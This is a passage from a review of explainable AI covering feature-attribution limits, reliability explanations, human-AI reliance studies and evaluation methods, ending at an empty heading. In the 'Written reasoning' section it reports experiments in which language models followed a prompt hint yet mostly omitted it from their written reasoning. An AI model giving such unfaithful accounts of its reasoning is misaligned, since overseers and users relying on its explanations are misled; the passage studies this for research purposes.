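The theorem has exceptions. Shapley values are reliable for linear models, including the doctor's logistic regression. The gradient, which is the model's local slope in each input, gives the right answer for very small changes. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. For example, a user can check whether the dose affects the output by changing the dose and running the model again. This works well for a specific question about a few inputs, but the user has to think of the question first and avoid inputs that describe impossible patients.

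The theorem is about what the model would do, not whether it is right. It still weakens the argument for using reasons as evidence, because a doctor checking whether the model handles asthma sensibly needs to know how asthma changes its output.

### Accurate models with different reasons

Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared the SHAP values of models that had predicted the same outcome, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but tree-based models often disagreed with linear ones. In one example, both models rated a defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age.

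Here, "the same prediction" means only the same label. One model could give that label a probability of 51% and the other 99%, which makes the disagreement between their explanations less surprising. The disagreement also doesn't show that either explanation is unfaithful, since each may describe its own model correctly.

Two models can make the same prediction for different reasons, which creates a difficulty for anyone who judges predictions by their reasons. Suppose both models predict that a defendant is high risk, one because of prior convictions and the other because of age. A judge who accepts the first prediction and rejects the second must be wrong about one of them, since the predictions are either both right or both wrong. Her preference might still be sensible over many defendants if models with better reasons are right more often, but showing that requires evidence from outcomes,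 which the explanations don't contain.

### Readers who generalise too far

A local explanation holds near one case, but the reader usually can't tell how far from that case it still holds. LIME gave "bad" a weight of +0.3 in the film review. A reader might conclude that the word makes reviews more positive, although "bad" alone lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.1.

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on 26 students who knew some machine learning. The students saw ten predictions, tried to guess the model's output on new cases, and tried again after seeing one or two explanations. They were asked to answer only when very confident. The models predicted income and re-arrest, and answered questions about two pictures.

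| Task | No explanation: correct (attempted) | One LIME explanation: correct (attempted) | One anchor: correct (attempted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55% (80%) | 68% (89%) | 100% (43%) |
| Re-arrest | 83% (64%) | 98% (55%) | 98% (25%) |
| Questions, first picture | 62% (40%) | 58% (72%) | 93% (32%) |
| Questions, second picture | 68% (31%) | 76% (54%) | 99% (27%) |

("Correct" is the share of attempted guesses that matched the model's output.)

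On the first picture, a LIME explanation made students attempt far more guesses without making them more accurate. With an anchor, they were better at judging when not to guess. But LIME did as well as anchors on re-arrest, and after two explanations it did slightly better on income (90% against 87%). The study was small, and it tested whether students could predict the model's output, not whether they could tell when it was wrong. Separate experiments have examined people's actual decisions.

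### Written reasoning

Large language models can write out their reasons in ordinary sentences. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes natural language explanations, which are free-text reasons for an answer, from chain-of-thought reasoning, which the model writes step by step before it answers. Both are local explanations because they concern one output. They are easier to read than a list of weights, and they can express how several facts combine.

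Sun separates three qualities of an explanation: faithfulness, plausibility (whether it seems coherent and understandable to people) and utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). Written reasoning makes it especially easy to confuse faithfulness with plausibility. A language model learns from human writing, so it can produce a convincing argument for an answer it reached another way.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding something to the prompt that could change its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful explanation would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models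 were trained to reason at length, and newer models may behave differently.

A hint is a simple influence that a model can follow without writing anything down. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in the same year that written reasoning is more informative when a task is so hard that the model needs the intermediate steps to solve it. Sun's thesis includes a framework for testing whether existing measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness are reliable, so single faithfulness percentages deserve some caution.

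Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful if the reader can check it. Suppose a language model recommends 35 mg of a drug and writes that the dose is 0.5 mg per kilogram and the patient weighs 70 kg. The doctor can look up the dose, read the weight on the chart and multiply. If everything is right, she has good grounds to accept the answer, however the model arrived at it. She can't check a list of SHAP values this way, because it describes the model and not the patient's condition. But this advantage disappears when the answer is a forecast. The doctor can confirm that a patient lives alone and has been in hospital five times, but these facts don't settle whether the patient will be readmitted within a month.

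## Explaining why a prediction is or is not reliable

A doctor who sees that the model is right about 65% of patients like hers can compare that figure with her own accuracy of 75%. But she can't work out from the figure alone what to do when she has information about the patient that the model lacks. A reliability explanation gives her the reason for the figure. For example, the model may err on these patients because their readmission depends on who looks after them at home, which its inputs don't cover. If she knows that this patient lives with a daughter who is a nurse, she has grounds for more than 65% confidence in a prediction of "no readmission".

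Researchers have explained why a prediction is or is not reliable using the model's record on similar cases, changes to the input that would remove the model's uncertainty, conflicts in the evidence the model was given, and descriptions of the kinds of cases it gets wrong.

### The record on similar patients

Doctors often diagnose a new patient by considering similar earlier ones, as *Bayesian Patchworks* (2018) points out. A hospital can support this habit by adding the model's own record:

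1. Keep a set of past patients whom the model did not see in training, with its prediction and the true outcome for each.
2. Find the 20 who most resemble the new patient.
3. Show the doctor their files, the predictions and the outcomes.

Suppose the new patient is of the rare type and the model predicts that she won't come back. Her 20 neighbours might look like this:

| Model's prediction | Came back within a month | Did not come back |
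|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 5 | 1 |
| No readmission | 6 | 8 |

The model was right about 13 of the 20 neighbours, or 65%. But it predicted "no readmission" for this patient, and it was right about only eight of the 14 neighbours who got that prediction, or 57%. With so few patients, the margin of error is about 26 points either way, so the count alone isn't enough to conclude that the doctor's judgement is better.

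Suppose the notes in the files show that all six patients who came back unexpectedly had gone home without a visiting nurse, while the other eight had one. The doctor can then find out whether her patient will have a nurse. The trust score would not have shown this difference, because it reduces the neighbours to a single ratio of distances.

A coincidence could also mislead her. If the files contain 200 independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the patients, about three will be true of all six by chance. So she also has to read the files of the eight correctly predicted patients. The chance that a given fact is true of all six and none of the eight is only 1 in 16,384.

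*Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) gives two reasons to doubt a prediction: the training data contain too few similar cases, or the outcomes of the similar cases vary. The doctor can see which reason applies. If even the nearest patients share none of her patient's diseases, the hospital needs more records of such patients. In the example, 11 similar patients came back and nine didn't, so their outcomes vary, and the hospital would do better to record something new about each patient, such as their nurse.

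The usefulness of showing neighbours depends largely on how the system chooses them and how people interpret them. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) simulates users who base their confidence on the true classes of similar past cases. This confidence mostly did better than the model's own on data about fraud, departing customers and speech sounds, but worse on a fourth dataset. Simulated users who ignored how similar each neighbour was did worst on every dataset, and the number of neighbours made a large difference on some. A screen that shows the doctor 20 files should therefore also show her how similar each one is to the current case.

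### Changes that would make the model certain

A second approach starts from an uncertain prediction and looks for the inputs responsible for the uncertainty. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest change that would make the model certain about a case while keeping the case realistic. They work mainly with Bayesian neural networks. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, so it is less certain where the training data don't determine the weights.

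For class predictions, they measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, H = −Σ p log p. With two classes, probabilities of 50% and 50% give an entropy of 0.69, and 95% and 5% give 0.20.

The obvious method would be to adjust the inputs directly until the entropy falls, but this tends to produce absurd cases. Antorán and colleagues mention the useless advice that an applicant would have got a loan had their age been −10. They therefore use an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on real cases. An encoder compresses each case into a short code z, and a decoder g turns the code back into a case. The search runs over codes and minimises

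H(g(z)) + λ × Σ |g(z)ᵢ − xᵢ|

where H(g(z)) is the model's uncertainty about the decoded case, the x's are the original inputs, and λ sets the price of changing them. The procedure is:

1. Encode the original case.
2. Decode the code and compute the model's uncertainty about the result.
3. Add the distance from the original.
4. Shift the code slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and return to step 2. The search stops after at most 35 rounds.
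5. Show the user which inputs changed. For continuous inputs, the display includes only shifts of at least 15 percentile points.

One question in their user study used COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend. It showed people that the model was uncertain about a white man under 25 who had one prior conviction and had reoffended before, but certain about a Black man of the same age and charge who had no prior convictions and had not reoffended. The comparison narrows the source of the uncertainty to race, prior convictions and earlier reoffending, but it doesn't show which of these mattered or whether the model was right about either man.

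Participants had to predict from such a pair whether the model would be certain about a third case. They were graduate students in machine learning, ten for each way of choosing the certain case, and each answered 18 questions. They were right 82% of the time when the method had generated the certain case, and 62% of the time when another person had picked it or it was chosen at random. They were right 53% of the time when a simpler method had generated it by changing the inputs in the direction in which uncertainty falls fastest. The explanations helped these students anticipate the model's uncertainty, but the students did not have to judge whether a prediction was correct or use one to make a decision.

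Antorán and colleagues propose explaining the reasons for a prediction only when the model is certain. An uncertain prediction, and any explanation of the reasons for it, may depend on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. In their experiments, they explained the uncertainty only for roughly the most uncertain fifth of the cases. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) also gives priority to explaining uncertainty. Because several different changes may remove the same uncertainty, it gives the user a set of them. It also adds a summary for the model as a whole.

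The method needs access to the model's internals to calculate how the uncertainty responds to small changes. It also needs a good autoencoder. When Antorán and colleagues used a weak one on handwritten digits, the method highlighted strokes that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce, whether or not those strokes had made the model uncertain. This is a concern for the doctor's rare patients, because an autoencoder that has seen mostly common patients may reconstruct a rare one as a common one. The explanation would then show only that the model would be certain about a different patient.

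The method would add little for an ordinary logistic regression like the doctor's. The model's entropy depends only on the predicted probability, so the model becomes "certain" whenever that probability moves far enough from one half. A change that moves it that far, such as two fewer hospital stays, only explains the output again. To learn about reliability, she needs an uncertainty estimate that also reflects how much data supports the prediction.

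### Conflicts in the evidence

Language models can explain their uncertainty in sentences. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, do this for models that read a claim and two or three passages of evidence and decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. (They call their method CLUE, as Antorán and colleagues had called theirs, but the two work differently.)

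Suppose a model checks the claim "Vitamin C prevents colds" against two passages. One reports fewer colds among marathon runners who took the vitamin, and the other reports no effect in the general population. A fact-checker who is told that the passages disagree, and that one covers only runners, can see that the conflict may disappear once the claim specifies who took it. She couldn't tell what to do next from a confidence of 60% for "refuted".

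The method produces such explanations in three steps:

1. Compute the entropy of the model's probabilities for the three verdicts.
2. Find pairs of phrases that the model connects strongly while answering, such as "prevents colds" and "no effect". The method takes these connections from the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word draws on every other word. A second language model then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
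3. Put the three most important pairs into a prompt that asks the model for its verdict and for an account of how these agreements and conflicts affect its confidence.

A variant also steers the model's attention towards the chosen phrases while it writes.

To test whether the explanations were faithful, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, measured how much the entropy changed, and checked whether the explanation mentioned the new word. A faithful explanation should mention the words that changed the uncertainty most. They ran this test with three models of 9 to 14 billion parameters on two datasets, one about health claims.

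| Way of producing the explanation | Correlation between change in uncertainty and mention of the word (range over six settings) |
|---|---|
| Plain request to explain the uncertainty | −0.130 to −0.028 |
| With phrase pairs | 0.005 to 0.089 |
| With phrase pairs and steering | 0.020 to 0.102 |

The improvement is consistent, but even the best correlation is very weak. A correlation of 0.1 means that one quantity accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. The explanations also included at most 44% of the phrase pairs the method had selected for them, and in that setting more than half of the pairs they included were not among those selected.

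Sun and colleagues also asked 12 people to rank three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the plain request and one from each version of the method. Random ranking would put one of the two versions first 67% of the time. The raters put one of them first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% of the time for overall quality, so the advantage is modest for helpfulness and close to nothing for overall quality. Sun and colleagues do report that both versions ranked above the plain request, though the raters often disagreed with each other.

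These judgements were only about the text of the explanations. Warren and colleagues have since run an experiment on reliance to test whether people make better decisions when given the explanations.

The method requires no labelled explanations or retraining, but it does require access to the model's probabilities and attention, which companies often don't release. It also covers only uncertainty that comes from the evidence. If the passages leave out the decisive fact, there may be no conflict to point to. Its main advantage is that readers can check the result. A fact-checker who is told that two passages disagree can read them, even if the explanation doesn't accurately describe what happened inside the model.

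### Descriptions of where the model errs

Someone who has tested a model can also tell its users in advance which cases it gets wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such statements behaviour descriptions. One example is that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. They recommend describing only common or serious failures, in simple words that tell users when and how to override the model.

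The researchers tested the idea on 225 online workers, who each classified 30 items. The tasks were to recognise fake hotel reviews, types of landscape in satellite images, and bird species. Some participants worked alone, others saw answers presented as an AI's, and a third group saw these answers with descriptions of the AI's behaviour. The researchers had invented the answers so that 19 of the 20 ordinary items were right, but only three of the ten items from two difficult groups. For those ten, the third group saw a warning, for example that the AI confuses two kinds of woodpecker 80% of the time.

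| Task | AI with descriptions, compared with working alone | AI with descriptions, compared with AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | More accurate, by 6 to 22 points | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | More accurate, by 0 to 16 points | No significant difference overall, but more accurate on woodpeckers |

(The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.)

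The right-hand column is the relevant one because the left-hand column mixes the effect of the descriptions with the effect of having an AI. The woodpecker results are the best evidence that descriptions help. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on woodpeckers than people who worked alone, but people who also saw the descriptions did not. On the bird task as a whole, people with descriptions also did better than either the AI or people alone. On the satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, so they had little room to improve. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate effects.

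It is more puzzling that the warnings made no significant difference on the ten difficult reviews. There were only two possible answers, and the warnings gave the AI's accuracy on such reviews as 40% or 20%. Participants could have got seven of the ten right just by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know what to do with the information. A low reliability figure may therefore need to come with a recommendation, even where the right response looks obvious.

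Cabrera and colleagues chose the difficult groups themselves. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automate this work:

1. Have people do the task alone and with the model, and record their answers and how often they use the model's.
2. Turn each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together.
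3. Search for regions, each with a centre and a radius, where people would gain most by changing how they use the model.
4. Give a language model 15 cases from inside a region and five from outside, and ask it to describe the difference.
5. Find the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, add both to the examples, and ask again.

For one set of road photographs, the first description was of a highway at night in various kinds of weather, and didn't mention that the road was empty. The method then found a photograph of a crowded city street that resembled this description. The language model revised the description, and the final version specified a clear and uncongested highway.

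Users then learn the regions in a short course. In each lesson, they answer an example, find out whether they and the model were right, and read the region's description with the advice to use or ignore the model there. The descriptions matter because people often draw the wrong conclusions from examples. In an earlier study by the same group, participants wrote their own descriptions of where a model failed. Only half were correct, and the participants who wrote them performed better than the rest.

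Mozannar and colleagues tried the course on spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and on answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They also tested recommendations that appeared on the screen whenever a case fell into one of the regions.

| | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
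| Person with model | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With model and course | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With model and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With model, course and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic lights, the course raised accuracy significantly (p = 0.042 after a correction for multiple tests), and people who took it did better than the model alone or people alone. It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement. Another group, which got feedback but no descriptions, practised on examples from regions that a different method had found and reached 80.4%. Chance could easily produce the gap between 80.4% and 82.6%.

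The course didn't help with the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people already had a warning in GPT-3.5's short explanations, which often expressed uncertainty. Recommendations without the course seemed to lower performance on these questions, though the drop was not significant after the correction. They also added about six seconds per question.

A description also has to use features that the decision maker can recognise before she decides. All participants in the traffic-light study saw a card with the model's accuracy on various groups of images, including 62% on those with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none. A participant can't tell which of these two figures applies to her image, because she is still trying to work out whether it contains a traffic light. The figure of 83% for images without cars is easier to use.

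These region descriptions are global because they cover the whole model, but they describe its reliability. Unlike a list of weights, they take outcomes into account, and a set of ten is short enough to learn. They tell the doctor about a single case once she recognises her patient in one of them or the system displays the one that applies. Considering only purely local or purely global explanations therefore leaves out an option that may serve her well. In the traffic-light task, people who had learned the regions beforehand gained nothing from seeing the recommendations again case by case.

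### When the estimate underneath is wrong

A reliability explanation inherits the errors of the estimate it explains. These errors are most dangerous when the model is confident and wrong. The arrangement that Antorán and colleagues propose would then show the user the reasons for the prediction but no warning. In fact-checking, for example, if two passages repeat the same false press release, the model is confident, and an explanation in the style of Sun and colleagues would cite the agreement between the passages as the reason.

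Similar past cases can mislead in the same way, as the asthmatics in the pneumonia data would have done. A doctor who looked them up could have noticed the problem only if their files mentioned intensive care.

Descriptions of regions depend on error counts, which are too low if they come from the model's training data. Mozannar and colleagues avoid such data for this reason and warn that inaccurate recommendations could make people's decisions worse. Error counts also go out of date. If the hospital retrains its model on more patients of the rare type but leaves the old warning on the screen, doctors will overrule predictions that have become reliable.

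People can sometimes detect a bad uncertainty estimate by looking at the cases it marks as uncertain. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) used a survey scenario with two models that read handwritten digits equally accurately. One was uncertain about badly written digits and the other about neat ones. Anyone who can read digits has reason to distrust the second model's uncertainty. A doctor could similarly check, in a sample of patients, whether a model is uncertain about those she finds hard to judge. This check is less conclusive for predicting readmission than for reading digits, because the model may have good reason to be uncertain about a patient who looks straightforward to her.

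## How to test whether an explanation is useful

Researchers have used several kinds of test to check whether a weight list, a local explanation or a warning about a difficult type of patient actually helps people or only looks helpful. A method can do well on one test and badly on another, so a claim that explanations work means little unless the reader knows what the people in the experiment had to do.

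### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In the most demanding, people use the explanations in their real work. For example, researchers check whether doctors who have the explanations make fewer diagnostic mistakes. An important baseline is how much another person's written explanation would help. For readmission, this could be a colleague's note on why the model tends to be wrong about such patients.

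A less demanding option is to give laypeople a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. The least demanding is to involve no people and compute a formal property of the explanation, such as its length. The LIME paper's tests with simulated users are of this last kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the property in question. One open problem they list is which properties are good substitutes for which applications.

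They also hypothesize that people who must justify a single decision need local explanations, while scientists need global ones. The proposal's claim about scope was therefore still untested in 2017.

Some claims in an explanation are best tested without people. Whether the model is right about 65% of rare patients doesn't depend on who reads the figure, so the proper test is to compare it with outcomes.

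### What each test measures

The tests in use bear on different premises of the proposal:

| Test | What people do | Depends on the true outcome? | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output on a case | No | 1 (people cannot use global descriptions) |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predict the output after a change to the case | No | 1 |
| Comparing reliability estimates with outcomes | Nothing | Yes | 2 and 3 (reliability varies, and someone can estimate it) |
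| Detecting wrong predictions | Judge whether a prediction is correct | Yes | Part of 4 (people rely on the model more appropriately) |
| Decision accuracy | Make the decision themselves | Yes | 4 |

Simulation tests are relevant to premise 1 only when the explanation describes the whole model, or when people have to build a general understanding of the model from explanations of single cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim define forward simulation without regard to the true outcome, because they want to measure the quality of the explanation alone. Forward simulation is therefore a poor test of premise 4. A doctor who could predict the readmission model's output for every patient, and always followed it, would be right about only 85% of them, while a colleague who couldn't predict any of its outputs but knew to overrule it on the rare type would be right about 87%.

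In the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the participants who were best at simulating the model were no better at judging when to follow it. Simulating a model might still help people notice absurd predictions.

Detecting wrong predictions comes closer to what the doctor needs, though it isn't always enough. If the outcome is yes or no, she knows the right answer once she knows the prediction is wrong. But someone who knows that a model has misidentified a bird still has to work out the species.

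### A controlled simulation study

Simulation experiments can give misleading results even as tests of whether people understand a model. LIME's display can include the model's predicted probability, which reveals the answer if people see it for the case they are tested on. People can also score well by guessing the true answer instead of the model's output. If a model is right 83% of the time, someone who knows all the true answers and nothing about the model will correctly predict 83% of its outputs.

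Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a study to avoid both problems. Half of their test cases were ones the model got wrong, so guessing the truth gave a score of only 50%. Everyone had to answer every question, whereas students in the earlier anchors experiment could skip cases they were unsure about. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted how a neural network would classify film reviews as positive or negative, or whether it would put a person's income above $50,000. The forward test had four steps:

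1. Study 16 examples with the true answers and the model's predictions.
2. Predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new cases.
3. Study the same examples again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the outputs for the same new cases again.

In the counterfactual test, students saw a case, its true answer, the model's prediction and an altered version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

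Besides LIME and anchors, Hase and Bansal tested prototypes, which show a similar known example, and a "decision boundary" method, which shows a series of small changes that reverse the prediction. A fifth method combined all four. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The left and right pairs of columns divide the same answers in two different ways.

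| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

(Bold marks differences with p < 0.05.)

Only two of the 20 differences are significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error are 8 to 13 points either way, so the study can't rule out useful effects for the other methods. It does show that a plausible explanation method may not noticeably improve people's understanding of a model.

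Anchors can fail because they give conditions that are enough to keep a prediction but don't show what would change it. In one failure, the model rated a review as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and students learned nothing about the new output.

The forward test also uses local explanations in an unusual way. Students saw explanations of some cases and had to generalise to others from memory, which some found hard, whereas the doctor would see an explanation of the case in front of her. The counterfactual test is closer to her situation, and prototypes helped in that test but not in the forward test.

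Students also rated on a seven-point scale how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. These ratings did not predict whether the students answered correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A modest link is therefore possible, but the result doesn't support the common practice of asking users which explanations they like.

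### Substitute tasks and stated trust

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a simulation task with a decision task. People recruited online looked at 24 photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI got six of the 24 wrong. Its explanations either showed four meals classed as similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

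In the simulation task, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 others judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with one type of explanation in the first half of the session and the other type in the second half.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation task: preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
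| Simulation task: predicted the AI correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Decision task: preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People making decisions were worse at catching the AI's mistakes when it explained itself with a list of ingredients than when it showed similar meals (p = 0.01). A designer who asked them would still have chosen the list, which 65% of them also trusted more. In the simulation task, the two types of explanation were equally effective and people preferred similar meals, so a designer who ran only that task would have chosen those for their popularity.

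Buçinca and colleagues suspect the results differed because people can't do the simulation task without studying the explanations, while someone judging a meal can skip them and accept the recommendation. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while saying their thoughts aloud, and eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the simulation task. Talking may have made them think harder about the explanations. A test of explanations meant for a busy ward therefore has to let doctors ignore them.

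The experiment covered one subject area and two types of explanation, and the clearest reversal was in preferences, not accuracy, so it does not show that substitute tasks always mislead. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

People who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations and 46% for those who worked alone. Explanations helped, but people who saw them still did no better than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time.

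### Reliance as a rate

Over-reliance and under-reliance become measurable as rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong predictions followed / all wrong predictions

under-reliance rate = correct predictions rejected / all correct predictions

Complementary performance requires the joint accuracy to exceed both the person's accuracy alone and the model's. In the readmission example, the model makes 1,500 wrong predictions and 8,500 correct ones. If the doctor's errors are independent of the model's within each type of patient, the rates are as follows, counting a prediction as followed whenever her final decision matches it:

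| Way of deciding | Agrees with the model | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the model | 67.5% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Always follow it | 100% | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Follow it for the common type only | 91.5% | 65% | 3.8% | 87% |

A doctor who never looks at the model agrees with it on about two thirds of her patients, because both are often right. Her over-reliance rate is still 25%, because she sometimes makes the same mistake on her own. So agreement can't measure how much a doctor relies on a model, let alone whether she relies on it well.

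The two rates also can't be added up, because one percentage point of under-reliance loses 85 correct forecasts here and one point of over-reliance loses only 15. The best decision method in the table still accepts 65% of the model's mistakes.

Researchers who record people's decisions before showing them the model's answer can tell whether they relied on the model or just happened to agree with it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two measures by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the model's answer when they were wrong at first and the model is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the model is wrong. The doctor who ignores the model scores 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, and the one who always follows it scores 100% and 0%.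 The doctor who follows it only for the common type scores 85% and 47%.

However, recording a first decision may change how people behave. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people predict which university students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong on four of the 15 cases. People who had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice accepted more of the wrong advice than people who saw it from the start. An earlier experiment found the opposite, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

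In the same experiment, the correlation between people's answers to a trust questionnaire and how often they agreed with the AI was only 0.25, so stated trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Even a perfect correlation would not make trust a good measure, because a doctor who trusts the model completely will also follow it on the rare type.

### Comparing people with an ideal user

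Judging a decision by its outcome can be unfair. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), Hullman, Kale and Hartline give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast, but it doesn't rain. Taking the umbrella may still have been the best choice, given what she knew and how much she minded getting wet. Hullman and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal user who has the same information, draws the right conclusions from it and picks the option with the best expected result.

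This comparison makes sense only if participants could in principle have worked out the best choice. They need to know their options, how the researchers will score their choices, and enough about how the information they see relates to outcomes. Of 46 recent studies of decisions with AI advice, 39 concluded that people decided badly in some way. According to Hullman and colleagues, only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to support that conclusion.

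When participants do have enough information, a shortfall can have several causes. A doctor in the readmission example might:

- start with a wrong idea of how often the model is right in general;
- misread the display, for instance by taking 65% for the patient's risk;
- read it correctly but fail to revise her opinion of the prediction;
- realise that the model is less reliable than she is on this patient and follow it anyway.

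A clearer display might fix the misreading but not the last problem. Misunderstanding the task itself can contribute to all four.

Guo and colleagues turn this approach into a calculation for people who choose between their own judgement and a model's. It starts from how often each of the two is right. With independent errors within each type, the doctor's 10,000 patients divide as follows:

| | Both right | Only the model right | Only the doctor right | Both wrong |
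|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common type | 5,400 | 1,800 | 600 | 200 |
| Rare type | 975 | 325 | 525 | 175 |
| All patients | 6,375 | 2,125 | 1,125 | 375 |

The baseline is the highest accuracy an ideal user can reach without any information about the individual case. Here it is 85%, which she gets by always following the model. Knowing each patient's type raises her accuracy to 87%. If she somehow always picked whichever of the two was right, she would miss only the 375 patients on whom both are wrong and reach 96.25%.

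The gaps between these figures limit how much each kind of information can add. The overall error record can't take the doctor above 85%, because it is the same for every patient. Knowing the type can add at most two points. Everything more specific, such as a finer reliability estimate or a fact about home care, can add at most another 9.25 points. A weight list is also the same for every patient, so it can take her above 85% only if she combines it with the patient's file.

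The upper figure can't be reached in practice, because when the doctor and the model disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, knowing which of them is right means knowing the outcome. The upper figure also depends on how much their errors overlap. It would be 100% if the two were never wrong about the same patient, but would fall to 87% if their errors overlapped as much as possible, and then nothing could improve on knowing the type.

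Researchers face the same difficulty with real data, where hardly any two cases are alike. Guo and colleagues get an upper estimate of the ideal user's performance, similar to the 96.25%, by letting her judge each case with hindsight. They get a lower estimate, similar to the 87%, by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. Their main results use the upper estimate, which may make people look further from the ideal than they are, but they report that the lower estimate supports the same conclusions.

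The calculation can also show what kind of help people need. Suppose a doctor sees each patient's type but ignores it, and follows the model in a random 90% of their disagreements. She gets 8,400 patients right, 300 fewer than an ideal user with the same information. An ideal user who also had to follow the model in 90% of disagreements would overrule it only on rare patients, and would get about 8,576 right. So about 124 of the doctor's 300 extra errors come from following the model too often, and about 176 from overruling it on the wrong patients.

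If she trusted the model less but still chose at random when to follow it, she would get even fewer patients right, although she currently follows it more often than the appropriate 74%. General warnings to be sceptical of AI carry this risk.

### What an explanation can add for an ideal user

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses the same approach to show that an explanation computed from a case's inputs and the model's prediction has no value for an ideal user who already has both. She knows how inputs relate to outcomes, so the explanation gives her no new information. Explanations can help only because real people don't make full use of the information they have.

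An ideal user would also know the 65% figure once she saw the patient's file, but a real doctor doesn't, because it summarises thousands of past outcomes that she has never seen. Lists of weights or SHAP values don't include outcomes, so she has to supply that knowledge herself. This is a reason to expect information about reliability to help more than information about reasons, but it isn't conclusive, because a doctor may already know a great deal that the right list of reasons would bring to mind.

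Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend measuring three quantities: how much an ideal user could gain from all the information about a case, how much of that gain people miss when they decide unaided, and how much people actually improve when they see the explanation. Researchers can estimate the first two before they show anyone an explanation. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment on the tone of product reviews and found that most of the explanations, on their own, added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's unaided decisions already contained. Showing the explanations changed accuracy by at most two percentage points.

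### A fair test of the proposal

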